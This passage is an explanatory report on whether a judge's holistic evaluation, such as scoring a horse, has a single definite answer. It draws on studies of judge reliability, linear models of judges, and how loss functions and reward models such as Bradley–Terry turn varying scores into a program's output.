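# Whether a Person's Overall Judgement Has One Definite Answer That a Program Can Learn

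## What would it mean for a judgement to have one definite answer?

A holistic judgement is an overall evaluation that a person makes by weighing many features together, without a stated formula. For example, a judge might look a horse over and score her 7 out of 10, or a teacher might mark an essay for general quality. Developers now train programs to make such judgements from records of people's decisions. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers who check these programs often assume each item has a single correct response, its "gold label". The assumption does no harm if the judge really considers the horse a 7. But if he would have said 6 yesterday, or would have been just as content to say 8, it is much less clear what the program should learn.

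In this report, a judgement has a definite answer if a single score is the judge's evaluation of the item, whether or not he reports it on a given day.

### The whole horse and the sum of her parts

Manuals for beginners teach judges to look at the whole horse, then its parts, then the whole again. Rausch's *Connecticut 4-H Horse Judging Guide*, written for an American youth organisation, has pupils begin with the horses' overall appearance, then "tear them apart", then "put them back together" for an overall evaluation. The middle step covers the balance of shoulder, midpiece and hindquarter, the straightness of the legs, muscling, the head and neck, and movement. Rausch attaches no weights to any of these. Depew, Heidorn and Neely, in another *4-H Horse Judging Guide*, tell the judge to evaluate the whole horse as a unit and not to dwell too much on fine points.

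In some classes, the judge scores each part of the performance and a rule combines the scores. For the hunter hack, in which each horse jumps two fences, Rausch advises the judge to score each jump from one to ten and add the two numbers. In western riding, every horse starts with 70 points, and the judge adds or subtracts up to one and a half points for each manoeuvre (the most common pattern has fourteen). Penalties are deducted, and the highest total wins.

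*A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes holistic from mechanical judgement by how the judge combines the information, not by what kind of information it is. Its example of a mechanical rule is the Apgar score, for which a clinician gives a newborn 0, 1 or 2 on each of five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone, and adds up the scores. A judgement put together "in the mind" is still holistic when the judge can explain it. Pupils in horse-judging contests, for example, say aloud why they placed one gelding over another, and acknowledge that the lower-placed horse has the better face. But they don't give weights for their reasons, so nobody could compute the placing from them.

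Adding up points still leaves some holistic judgement, because somebody has to decide that a jump was worth an 8, and there is no formula for that either. The question is then whether the judgement of the jump, rather than of the horse, has one definite answer.

### Correctness, agreement and the single judge

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the horse has a correct score, whether different judges agree on her score, and whether one judge has one answer.

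Horse people seem to hold more than one view of whether a judgement can be correct. Depew and colleagues regard the horse as an athlete, and want judgements of her build to relate to how she performs and whether she stays sound. On that view, a score can turn out wrong if a highly placed horse goes lame because of her legs. Medicine has clearer cases, such as the mammograms and images of the lower spine that Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) used in *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, for which follow-up research had supplied the right diagnosis. Pacific Northwest Extension's *4-H Horse Judging Manual*, by contrast, describes judging as "an art where an authoritative person expresses his/her opinion", which leaves less room for the opinion to be wrong. But the judge must still compare each horse with the accepted ideal of her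 breed, which limits the opinions a judge can reasonably give. For sports in which the manner of execution decides the winner, such as diving, *Officiating in Aesthetic Sports* defends the expectation that knowledgeable, sensitive and experienced judges will give correct accounts.

*The Myth Of Subjective Judging, Part 1*, a Chronicle of the Horse article by Chad Oldfather, argues that judges can disagree without being subjective. Oldfather is a law professor and the self-described non-horsey father of two young riders. In hunter classes, horses jump a course and the judge marks style, but the rules offer little beyond phrases such as "an even hunting pace". Judges fill the gap from experience and belong to rival schools of thought, so two licensed judges may well place the same class differently. Oldfather calls this "imprecise, which is not the same thing as subjective", because a judge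 who follows a school applies a developed set of ideas rather than a private taste, such as a liking for bay horses.

He also says that to become a judge, a candidate must show that her placings are close enough to those of existing judges. Some of the agreement among licensed judges therefore comes from selection, and would exist whether or not the horses had correct scores. Depew and colleagues complain that the show ring has often over-emphasised bulging muscle, when long, smooth muscle makes movement more efficient. If they are right, many judges have agreed on a mistake. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that people who label data for programs may likewise all misread a concept in the same way.

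Neither of these questions settles whether one judge has one answer. Two judges could always disagree even if each was consistent, with one always giving the mare 5 and the other always giving her 8. A panel's average could also stay the same while every member's scores changed. Testing a single judge means showing him the same horse again, and researchers who work with language data seldom do the equivalent. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and others, which found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of that research reported whether the same person gave the same label twice. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed about the practice replied, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

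### Ten scores for one mare

Suppose a judge scores the same photographs of a mare ten times on a scale from 0 to 10, with enough time between scorings to forget his earlier answers. He gives her 5 six times and 8 four times. The average is 6.2, a score he never gave. At least five different explanations could account for these scores.

He may have one fixed value for the mare and report it with error, a little low on a tired morning and a little high on a cheerful one. His scores should then cluster around that value, with small errors more common than large ones, and their average should settle as he gives more ratings. A longer look at the mare should narrow the spread. The simplest version of this account fits his scores badly, because a value near 6 should have produced plenty of 6s and 7s, and there are none. It is possible that his value is 5 and he missed it by exactly three points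 all four times, but that would be a strange pattern of error.

Or the judge may have no fixed value for the mare, only a stable tendency to score her 5 about six times in ten and 8 the rest of the time. Litvinova and colleagues work with a model that shows how this could happen. A person choosing between two options draws an odd number of cues from what he sees or remembers, and goes with the majority. If he judges the same case again, he draws new cues, which may favour the other option. If P is the chance that he picks a given option, the chance that two of his judgements differ is 2P(1 − P). With P at 0.6 for the mare, that is 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. If he draws three cues each time, each cue need favour the 5 only about 57 per cent of the time to produce this split. Every batch of ten scores should then contain roughly the same mix, in no particular order, and nothing about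 the day should predict the score.

There is no sharp border between this and a fixed value, though. If the same judge drew hundreds of cues, that slight tilt would make him say 5 almost every time, and it would be natural to call 5 his answer.

A third explanation is that the scores depend on something nobody recorded. Perhaps the judge gave the 8s on days when he had just looked at poor horses, and the 5s on days when he had just looked at good ones. He would then have a fixed score for each context, and would seem to waver only because the record mixes the two. We could test this by controlling the context and checking that his score changes only when the context does. This explanation would produce two clusters of scores with nothing in between, but other explanations could too. Even if the test succeeded, it wouldn't show which context, if either, is the proper one for judging a mare.

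The judge's standards may also be coarser than the scale. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of asking for a rating. Under forced choice, the rater must pick one option. Under the alternative, he marks every option he finds reasonable, and these make up his response set. A rater's response set can be stable even if his forced choices vary within it. To test for this, one could repeatedly ask the judge to tick every score he could accept for the mare, and see whether he ticks the same ones each time while his single picks vary. The set probably doesn't include every score from 5 to 8, because if he picked evenly among those four, ten ratings without a 6 or a 7 would turn up only about once in a thousand tries. A set of only 5 and 8 sounds odd but fits better. He might accept two ways of weighing a horse,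 one that puts the legs first and gives 5 and another that puts balance first and gives 8, but reject a compromise between them.

Finally, the judge may have no evaluation of the mare until somebody asks for one. He knows horses and has looked at the photographs, but he forms the score on the spot. The wording of the question, the scale, and whatever he was just thinking about should then all affect the score, and there should be no neutral setting in which it returns to an earlier value. Steady scores would be only weak evidence against this, because a judge who remembers saying 5 can keep saying it. This possibility is also hard to distinguish from the judge having a separate score for each context, since the two differ over whether the scores exist before anyone asks, and nobody can observe that directly.

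A judge has a definite answer without qualification only if his score is fixed. If his score depends on the context, he has a definite answer once the context is specified. The other cases are forms of indeterminacy, where no single score is the judge's evaluation, even given all the facts about him.

### Error, ambiguity, vagueness and disagreement

People who work with ratings use overlapping terms to explain scattered scores, and they don't all use them the same way. Harvey and colleagues call it an error when a rater fails to follow the instructions, often because of fatigue. A judge who misses a crooked hock has made an error, and so has one who reads the scale upside down. A score can be an error even when more than one score is acceptable. If the judge would accept either a 5 or an 8 for the mare, a 3 is still an error, but the difference between a 5 and an 8 is not.

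Ambiguity is a property of the question. Guerdan and colleagues (2024) call a task ambiguous if it gives too little information to identify one interpretation. In their example, raters must mark the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" as derogatory or not. An American may read "Cheesehead" as a fond name for a Green Bay Packers supporter, while a Dutch rater may read it as a slur from the Second World War. The task has two correct responses even though each rater may have one definite answer, so an ambiguous task does not show that a rater's own judgement is indeterminate. "Score this mare" is ambiguous in the same way if it could mean as a broodmare or as a child's pony, and one more sentence of instruction would make it clear.

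Harvey and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from what they call impossibility, where the item itself contains too little information. The mare's photographs have this problem too. They do not show movement, which Rausch counts among the major points of a horse, so some of the judge's wavering might come from guessing how she trots.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports wide agreement that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. A judge told to score the mare as a riding horse still has no line at which a sloping shoulder turns a 7 into an 8. Words like "good" also leave open which qualities matter and how to combine them, as the entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains. That entry treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible readings are very close, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than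 186 cm". For ratings, it seems better to separate vagueness from ambiguity, because further instructions resolve ambiguity more easily. Enough instructions could remove all the vagueness too, but the judge would then be following a formula, and the judgement would no longer be holistic.

Two judges disagree when they give different scores, which can result from error, ambiguity, vagueness or settled differences between them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports a case study in which labellers' disagreements mostly reflected stable personal tendencies, and certain pairs consistently agreed or diverged. Random noise around one shared truth would not produce that pattern. A judge who reliably marks down heavy muscle will keep disagreeing with a colleague who likes it, and that regularity suggests that each of them has a steady answer.

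### What a program can return

A program computes a function if it returns the function's output for every input in the function's domain. A function assigns exactly one output to each input, but that output can contain several scores, so a judgement without a single answer is not necessarily beyond a program. For example, the number 9 has two square roots, 3 and −3, and a program can return the pair. Similarly, it can return a set of scores for the mare, or a probability for each score.

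| What the judge has | What the function takes in | What it returns for the mare |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed value, reported with error | The photographs | One score |
| A stable spread | The photographs | 5 with probability 0.6, 8 with probability 0.4 |
| A score for each context | The photographs and the context | 5 in one context, 8 in the other |
| A range of acceptable scores | The photographs | The set of 5 and 8 |
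| Nothing until the question comes | The photographs, the question and the judge's state of mind | One score, for that occasion |

The last row is hard to apply in practice because nobody has a record of the judge's state of mind. Without that record, a program could still return probabilities, so the lack of a single score does not imply that a judgement cannot be computed.

Many programs already produce more than one score internally. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a program that names plants from pictures by giving every class a probability, after which a further step usually reports the most likely one. Applied to the mare's probabilities, that step would report a 5 and discard the 8s. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when language models rated the same piece of text ten times, with some randomness switched on, their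 scores shifted from one run to the next. But a program that scores the mare 6.2 every time is no evidence that the judge has a definite score for her, because training always yields some output.

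## How is a program taught to imitate a judge, and what does it learn?

A program learns to imitate a judge from a record of items and the judge's decisions about them. Training adjusts the program until its outputs come close to those decisions. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces the idea to a 1923 farming article by Henry A. Wallace, who later became Vice-President of the United States. Wallace suggested using linear models, which multiply each feature of an item by a weight and add up the results, to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind".

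### Corn judges

At corn shows in the early twentieth century, judges compared farmers' best ears with an ideal. In *Comment*, an essay on Wallace's corn breeding, Marcus describes the scorecard that Perry Holden of Iowa State promoted, which covered the length of the ear, the size of the kernels and "cheerfulness". Holden believed that the best-looking ears would make the best seed. Wallace doubted this, and in 1904 he planted 33 of the finest ears he could find, one to a row, and measured the harvest. The rows ranged from heavy-yielding to almost barren. Love and Wentz (1917), in *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, later concluded that a show judge could not pick high-yielding seed ears by their appearance.

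After disappointing yield tests, Holden changed how much some features counted on his scorecard and complained that judges often failed to follow it. A bad scorecard is a different problem from judges applying a good one badly, and a model of the judge can only help with the second. If the judge overvalues pretty kernels, a program that imitates him will too.

Wallace was well placed to suggest such a model. According to *Henry Wallace and statistics* (Kempthorne, 1993), he had taught himself regression and correlation to study farm prices. In 1924 he taught them to staff at Iowa State, using calculating equipment borrowed from an insurance company.

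### A formula for one judge

Psychologists took up the method in the 1950s and 1960s. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) sets out the steps. Somebody first describes each item with numbers, called cues, such as marks out of ten for a horse's legs, balance and head. The judge then gives each of many horses an overall score. Finally, a regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the formula's scores and the judge's.

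For an imaginary judge, the result might be 1 + 0.5 × legs + 0.3 × balance + 0.1 × head. A mare with 6 for legs, 7 for balance and 8 for head would get 6.9. Dawes explains that the psychologist Paul Hoffman called these models "paramorphic", meaning that a weighted sum can simulate a judge's decisions even if his thinking works in some other way.

Goldberg reports that for many kinds of clinical decision, a simple linear formula could predict a judge's responses about as closely as the judge's own reliability would allow. The formula is perfectly reliable because the same cues always produce the same score, whereas a human judge gets bored, tired or ill and may score the same case differently next time.

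### Clinicians against their own models

Goldberg wanted to know whether the formula might therefore be more accurate than the judge it came from. He needed cases with a known answer, so he used judgements that another psychologist, Paul Meehl, had collected from 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience. These clinicians had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using only the patients' results on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that produces a profile of 11 scores.

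The 861 patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and 47 per cent were diagnosed with psychosis. Each psychologist rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl chose this task because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum should miss.

Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then correlated the ratings and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The psychologists averaged 0.28 and their formulas 0.31. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 25 of the 29 cases, and no psychologist was much more accurate than the formula in the other four. The most accurate psychologist reached 0.39 and the most accurate formula 0.43.

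Goldberg also tested the formulas on cases they were not fitted to. When he built them from half of the profiles and tested them on the other half, they still won 86 per cent of the comparisons. When he built them from only a tenth of the profiles, about 86 cases, they won 72 per cent.

The formula can be more accurate than the psychologist it imitates. Suppose that each of his ratings is the formula's score plus an error that has nothing to do with the patient. The error cannot help predict the diagnosis, so it makes his ratings less accurate than the formula's scores. His accuracy would then be the formula's accuracy multiplied by the correlation between his ratings and the formula's scores. That correlation averaged 0.77, so the typical psychologist's accuracy would be about 0.24.

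But the psychologists averaged 0.28, so their departures from the formula cannot all have been useless. Goldberg accounts for this with an equation from earlier work on judgement:

accuracy of judge = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ is how well a linear formula predicts the judge's answers. G is the correlation between the two formulas' scores. C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, so it is positive when the judge picks up something real that a weighted sum misses.

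The accuracy of the judge's formula is G × Rₑ. Replacing the judge with the formula therefore gains G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) in accuracy and loses the second half of the equation. With Goldberg's average values, the gain is about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05. The formulas were more accurate because the psychologists' inconsistency lowered their accuracy slightly more than their extra insight raised it.

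Rₛ reflects both a judge's inconsistency and his consistent departures from a weighted sum. For example, a judge might give extra credit only when good legs and good balance come together, which no weighted sum can capture, and he might do so in exactly the same way every time. Somebody would have to show him the same cases twice to separate this pattern from inconsistency.

Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings worked better than modelling a typical psychologist. The pooled ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to them did slightly worse, at 0.33. Goldberg concludes that pooling had already removed most of the unreliability. But averaging also removes the psychologists' lasting differences of opinion, so the pooled rating may not match what any one of them thought. If they all share a mistake, as Holden's judges may have done, neither pooling nor modelling will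 correct it.

### How much of the judge is in the model?

The natural reading of Goldberg's result is that the formula captured the psychologist's real policy and left out the errors he made on bad days. If so, a judge might have a definite answer, and the model would be a better record of it than his own scores.

Dawes points out that this reading needs a further test. If the judge's policy makes his model accurate, the model should beat formulas whose weights came from elsewhere. To test this, he and Bernard Corrigan had generated 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of five tasks, fixing only the direction of each feature so that, for example, a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every feature the same weight. The numbers below are correlations with the right answer.

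| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

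On average, the random formulas did about as well as the models of the judges, and the equal weights beat the models in all five tasks. So most of the improvement seems to come from using sensible features consistently rather than from anything particular to the judge.

Random weights do so well because different formulas can give similar scores. Suppose one judge counts legs twice as heavily as balance, and another does the opposite. If legs and balance are unrelated among the horses and vary equally, the two judges' scores will still correlate at 0.80. A formula that predicts a judge well may therefore have the wrong weights, or even the wrong form. In the ellipse experiment, the experimenters calculated the true values by multiplying pairs of features and adding the products, yet a plain sum of the features correlated with those values at 0.97.

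Dawes knew of one published exception to the rule that models beat their judges. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. The officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly on average, and their models 72 per cent. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When he rescaled them and refitted the models, 72 per cent of the models beat the officers they imitated. Whether a model beats its judge can therefore depend on how the features are scaled.

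Dawes argues that people are much better at noticing and coding the right features than at combining them. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the doctors' coded features did predict survival.

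All these comparisons rely on an outcome, such as a diagnosis, that the researcher can use to check whether the judge or the model was nearer the truth. Random weights would do as well as the judge's own at predicting whether the mare will stay sound. That matters a great deal if we want his evaluation of the mare rather than a prediction. There may be no outcome to check the judge's departures from the formula against, so a developer who discards them as noise is assuming that they were not part of his judgement.

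### Learning from ratings, actions and comparisons

Programs today can work directly from photographs or text, so nobody has to mark each shoulder by hand first. They can also learn rules much more complicated than a weighted sum. They still need a record of how the judge judges, usually ratings, actions or comparisons.

Learning from ratings, a form of supervised learning, is closest to what Goldberg did. The program calculates a score from the photographs of a horse, using a large set of adjustable numbers. A loss function turns the gap between this score and the judge's into a penalty. The training procedure changes the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over many horses. The developer then tests the program on horses that were not used in training.

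*Scaling of Ratings* (Brown and Daniel, 1990) uses a simple model to explain that a rating depends both on how good something looks to the judge and on how good he thinks something must look to earn each number. In its illustration, three observers who see the same merit in an item rate it 8, 10 and 6. If a developer mixes ratings from several judges, some of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from how the judges use the scale.

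Imitation learning can instead use a record of what the judge did, such as where he stood, which horse he called back for another look, and which he placed first. The simplest version treats each situation as the input and his next action as the output, and trains the program the same way as for ratings. Like scores, actions can split between distinct choices. If he examines half the horses from directly in front and half from the side, a program that learns his average position will output one in between, which he never uses.

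Another version, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what the judge was aiming at by finding a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, under which his actions would make sense. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that this method assumes a person's behaviour comes close to maximising such a number. They also cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that behaviour alone cannot rule out that a person is trying to get what he likes least. A judge who puts the grey mare first might admire her, or he might be deliberately choosing the horse he thinks worst, and the developer has to assume that the second explanation is false.

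In a comparison, the judge sees two items and picks the better one. Brown and Daniel note that this avoids the problem of how he uses the scale, because he never has to decide what deserves an 8. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any single item a score. They can then train another program, such as a chatbot, to produce items that score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

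A developer can also skip most of this and ask a language model to rate the mare as the judge would. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, so after a request for a score it has a probability for "5", "8" and every other number. The developer may include some of the judge's past scores in the request or train the model further on them. Otherwise, the probabilities come from text by many other people and may have little to do with this judge.

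The developer must still turn the probabilities into a score. If the model gives 60 per cent to a 5 and 40 per cent to an 8, taking the most likely score always gives 5, taking the weighted average gives 6.2, and drawing a score at random according to these probabilities gives a mixture of 5s and 8s. Whether the program looks decisive or hesitant depends on which method the developer chooses, and the judge has no part in that choice.

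### Three answers from the same ten scores

The developer makes a similar choice when picking the loss function for training. Suppose a program trains on all ten scores from the judge who scored the mare 5 six times and 8 four times. The photographs are the same each time, so a program that returns a single number must return the same one for all ten. The best number depends on how the loss function measures error.

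With squared error, the penalty for each miss is the square of its size. If the program returns s, the total penalty is 6(s − 5)² + 4(s − 8)². This is 36 if the program returns 5, and 54 if it returns 8. The lowest possible total is 21.6, at the average of 6.2. Squaring penalizes large misses so heavily that being moderately wrong every time gives a lower total than being exactly right some of the time and far off the rest.

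With absolute error, the penalty is the size of the miss. The total penalty is 12 for an answer of 5, 14.4 for 6.2 and 18 for 8, so the program returns 5. Moving up from 5 takes the answer further from six of the scores and closer to only four. Absolute error leads to the median, the middle value when the scores are put in order.

A developer can also get an 8 by penalizing a score that is too low for a horse twice as heavily as one that is too high. Returning 5 then carries a penalty of 24, while returning 8 carries a penalty of 18.

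With log loss, the program instead returns a probability for each score. The penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the score the judge chose. The penalties for the mare total about 9.84 if the program gives the 5 a probability of 90 per cent and the 8 the rest, 6.93 if it splits them evenly, and 6.73 if it gives them 60 and 40 per cent. The last total is the lowest possible, so minimising log loss recovers the proportions in the record.

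Even this depends on what the program can output. If the developer restricts it to a bell curve, the best fit centres on 6.2 with a standard deviation of about 1.5. The most likely whole score is then 6, although the judge never gave a 6.

| Training objective | What the program returns for the mare |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 6.2 |
| Absolute error | 5 |
| Absolute error, with low scores penalised double | 8 |
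| Log loss over separate scores | 60% for 5, 40% for 8 |
| Log loss with a bell curve | A curve centred on 6.2 |

The answers also differ in how sensitive they are to small changes in the record. If the judge had said 8 on two of the days when he said 5, the squared-error answer would move only from 6.2 to 6.8, but the absolute-error answer would jump from 5 to 8.

The results would be the same if the scores came from ten judges, six of whom always gave the mare 5 and four of whom always gave her 8, because the record is identical once the developer removes the judges' names. A program trained with squared error returns 6.2 whether the judges disagree with one another, one judge's answer varies, or one judge has no definite answer. A program trained with log loss learns the 60/40 split between 5 and 8, but that split is also the same in all three cases.

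Most training records contain only one score for each horse, which hides the problem without removing it. A program must treat horses it cannot tell apart alike, so ten similar mares with one score each can have the same effect on it as one mare with ten scores.

### Reward models and the judge who goes in circles

Comparisons might seem to avoid all this, since the judge never has to give a number. But a reward model puts the numbers back. The usual way to do so is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a score r and uses the difference between two scores to predict which item will win:

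P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, A wins half the time. She wins about 70 per cent of the time if she is ahead by 0.85, and about 88 per cent if she is ahead by 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the judge's recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing log loss on the comparisons. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every horse's score would not change the probabilities.

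The Bradley–Terry formula is a special case of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality, in which the chance that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the option's expected value to him. β measures how reliably he picks the better option. When β is zero he chooses at random, and as it grows he almost always chooses the best. The Bradley–Terry formula is the case with two options and β set to 1. A judge who prefers A 70 per cent of the time might see a small difference in value and choose reliably, or see a large one and choose unreliably. We cannot tell which from comparisons of these two horses, because the predictions depend only on β multiplied by the difference.

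The model also assumes that preferences fit along a line. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time, and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, then the two score gaps of 0.85 add up, and A should beat C about 84 per cent of the time. If C beats A 70 per cent of the time instead, the judge's preferences are circular, and no set of scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A.

Training will still produce scores. Suppose the judge compares each pair 100 times, and each horse wins 70 times against one rival and 30 times against the other, for a total of 100 wins in 200 comparisons. At the best fit, the model must predict as many wins for each horse as she actually had. Only equal scores achieve this. With equal scores, the model predicts that each horse wins half of her comparisons. If the scores differed, it would predict more than 100 wins for the horse with the highest score.

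So the reward model gives all three horses the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair, as it would for a judge who tossed a coin each time. The judge who goes in circles has a strong and regular pattern of choices, but the model captures none of it. A program that predicted each pair separately, without scoring each horse, could have predicted the 70 per cent figures.

Three judges can produce a circle like this even if each has a perfectly consistent ranking. If the first ranks the horses A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Their pooled choices form a circle with every pair at 67 per cent, and a reward model would score the horses equally, although none of the judges thinks they are equal. One judge could produce the same record if he put legs first on some days, balance on others and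 movement on the rest.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that developers typically pool preferences from many people in this way. They think reward learning suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their different values on one scale. Horse judging looks like such a task, because a judge who enters the ring has agreed to rank the horses. However, he might rank the same horses differently tomorrow.

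None of these methods checks whether the judge had a definite evaluation to learn. If a developer replaced his scores with rolls of a die, a program trained with squared error would learn to score every horse close to 3.5, and would give the same horse the same score every time. That program would fail a harder test, which is to predict the judge's scores for new horses. But a program could pass that test by learning that the judge generally scores sound, balanced horses higher, even if he wavers between 5 and 8 on this mare. Evidence about whether he has one score for her has to come from the judge himself, starting with how he scores her when he sees her again.

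## Does the same judge give the same score twice?

Researchers measure a judge's consistency by correlating two sets of scores the judge gave the same animals, but many studies of judging report only correlations between different judges.

A judge can change every score between two rounds and still have a correlation of 1 between them, for example by marking every horse a point lower the second time. Suppose there is no such shift, and his scores for different horses have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. His two scores for the same horse will then typically differ by about half a point if the correlation is 0.95, about a point if it is 0.80, and a point and a half if it is 0.50.

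### Animals judged twice

In 1978 Ruth Phelps and James Shanteau published a study of livestock judges who rated pigs for breeding quality. Later writers on expertise give the average correlation between a judge's repeated ratings as 0.96, and between different judges' ratings as 0.50. These figures are second-hand. The summary of Phelps's dissertation in Kansas State University's *Ruth Phelps, Ph.D* includes neither, but it does describe the design. The judges rated imaginary young sows from written descriptions covering 11 features, and real ones from photographs. They used 9 to 11 pieces of information from the descriptions but generally fewer than three from the photographs, which Phelps explained by saying that features go together in real pigs. If the 0.96 comes from the written descriptions, it may overstate how consistent a judge would be with live pigs, because a judge who reads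 that a sow has sound legs doesn't have to assess the legs himself.

Goeke had four judges score 344 photographs of 161 Jersey cows on a scale from 0 to 17. Each judge scored every photograph twice, in five half-day sessions over two and a half weeks. The correlation between a judge's first and second scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.91 across the four judges. It was 0.91 when both scores were given in the same session and 0.81 when they were given in different sessions. The judges may have remembered some of their scores from earlier the same day, or their standards may have drifted between sessions. Either way, the lower figure is a better guide to how consistently a judge would score the same cow a month later.

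Bowen, Tabor and colleagues (2025), in *The Equine Quality of Movement Score*, tested a system for scoring how horses move. Three physiotherapists and three vets watched videos of 20 horses doing 30 standard movement tests, in a random order, and scored them in two rounds two weeks apart. The correlation between the same assessor's scores in the two rounds was 0.95. Memory probably explains little of this, because so many scores would be hard to remember for two weeks. But the system matches each number to a description and directs assessors to key features. This guidance probably makes scores more repeatable, and it also makes the judgement less holistic.

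People who score lameness seem less consistent. *Should we agree to disagree?* (Gmel, Gmel and colleagues, 2020) collects earlier results that use kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.68 between repeated scores by the same assessor, and from 0.17 to 0.52 between different assessors.

### Seven judges and 24 stallions

In their own study, Gmel and colleagues measured only agreement between judges. Seven of the nine official breeding judges for the Franches-Montagnes, a Swiss breed, watched 24 stallions walk and trot. They scored traits such as "regularity and harmony" from 1 to 9 without conferring. Gmel and colleagues calculated intraclass correlations, which here give the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the horses. The correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.49, so those differences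 accounted for less than half of the variation in every trait. All seven judges had the same training, but one used the whole scale fairly evenly while another gave mostly 7s.

The choice of horses partly explains these low figures. All 24 were approved breeding stallions, and their average scores for the various traits fell between 6.4 and 6.8. When horses are similar, small differences between judges make up a large share of the variation. If Gmel and colleagues had added a dozen poor movers, the intraclass correlations would probably have risen even if the judges were no more consistent.

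Druml, Dobretsberger and Brem (2016), in *Ratings of equine conformation*, found correlations of 0.30 to 0.55 between the scores that eight people gave for the build of 102 Lipizzan stallions. They also recorded each stallion's shape from standardised images, using 246 points on the body. When they compared each person's scores for each of six traits with these shapes, they found no link in 58 per cent of cases. A person whose scores had no such link might still give the same scores again, because he could be responding to something the measurements leave out, or to a fixed idea about the stallion unrelated to its build.

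Differences between judges are even harder to interpret when the judges affect what they are judging. In *Rider effects on rideability scores, behaviour, and tension*, Christensen, Munk and colleagues had ten professional riders each ride the same ten dressage horses and score them from 1 to 10 for rideability, roughly how comfortable and easy a horse is to ride. The scores for one horse ranged from 1 to 8. Horses that resisted more got lower scores, and some riders seem to have caused more discomfort than others. So the rider who gave the 1 may simply have had a worse ride than the one who gave the 8.

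Researchers can also mistake a correlation between two kinds of mark for a measure of reliability. In Olympic dressage, judges sum up each performance with four overall marks, for the horse's paces, impulsion and submission and for the rider. *Variability of scores in the 2008 Olympic dressage competition* (Hawson, McLean and McGreevy, 2010) found correlations between these marks ranging from 0.22 to 0.59. The lowest was between paces and submission. Perfectly consistent judges could have produced it, because a horse can move beautifully and still resist her rider. In the smaller of the two competitions studied, with 25 horses, the submission mark had no significant correlation with 19 of the 32 scores for separate movements. Hawson and colleagues conclude that judges find submission hard to score. That may be right, but with so few horses a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant,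 so the test would have missed weaker ones.

Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that experts must agree with one another to count as experts, and he reported an average correlation of only 0.55 between three pathologists. The hunter judges Oldfather describes would struggle to meet that requirement because they belong to rival schools, even if each judge followed his own school faithfully. Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, asks that judges be consistent with themselves as well as agree with one another. He compared wine judging with six other fields, including medicine, auditing and weather forecasting. In every field, judges agreed with themselves more than with one another. On average, wine judges did substantially worse on both measures than people in the other fields, although judges in every field varied enormously.

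### Three sources of noise

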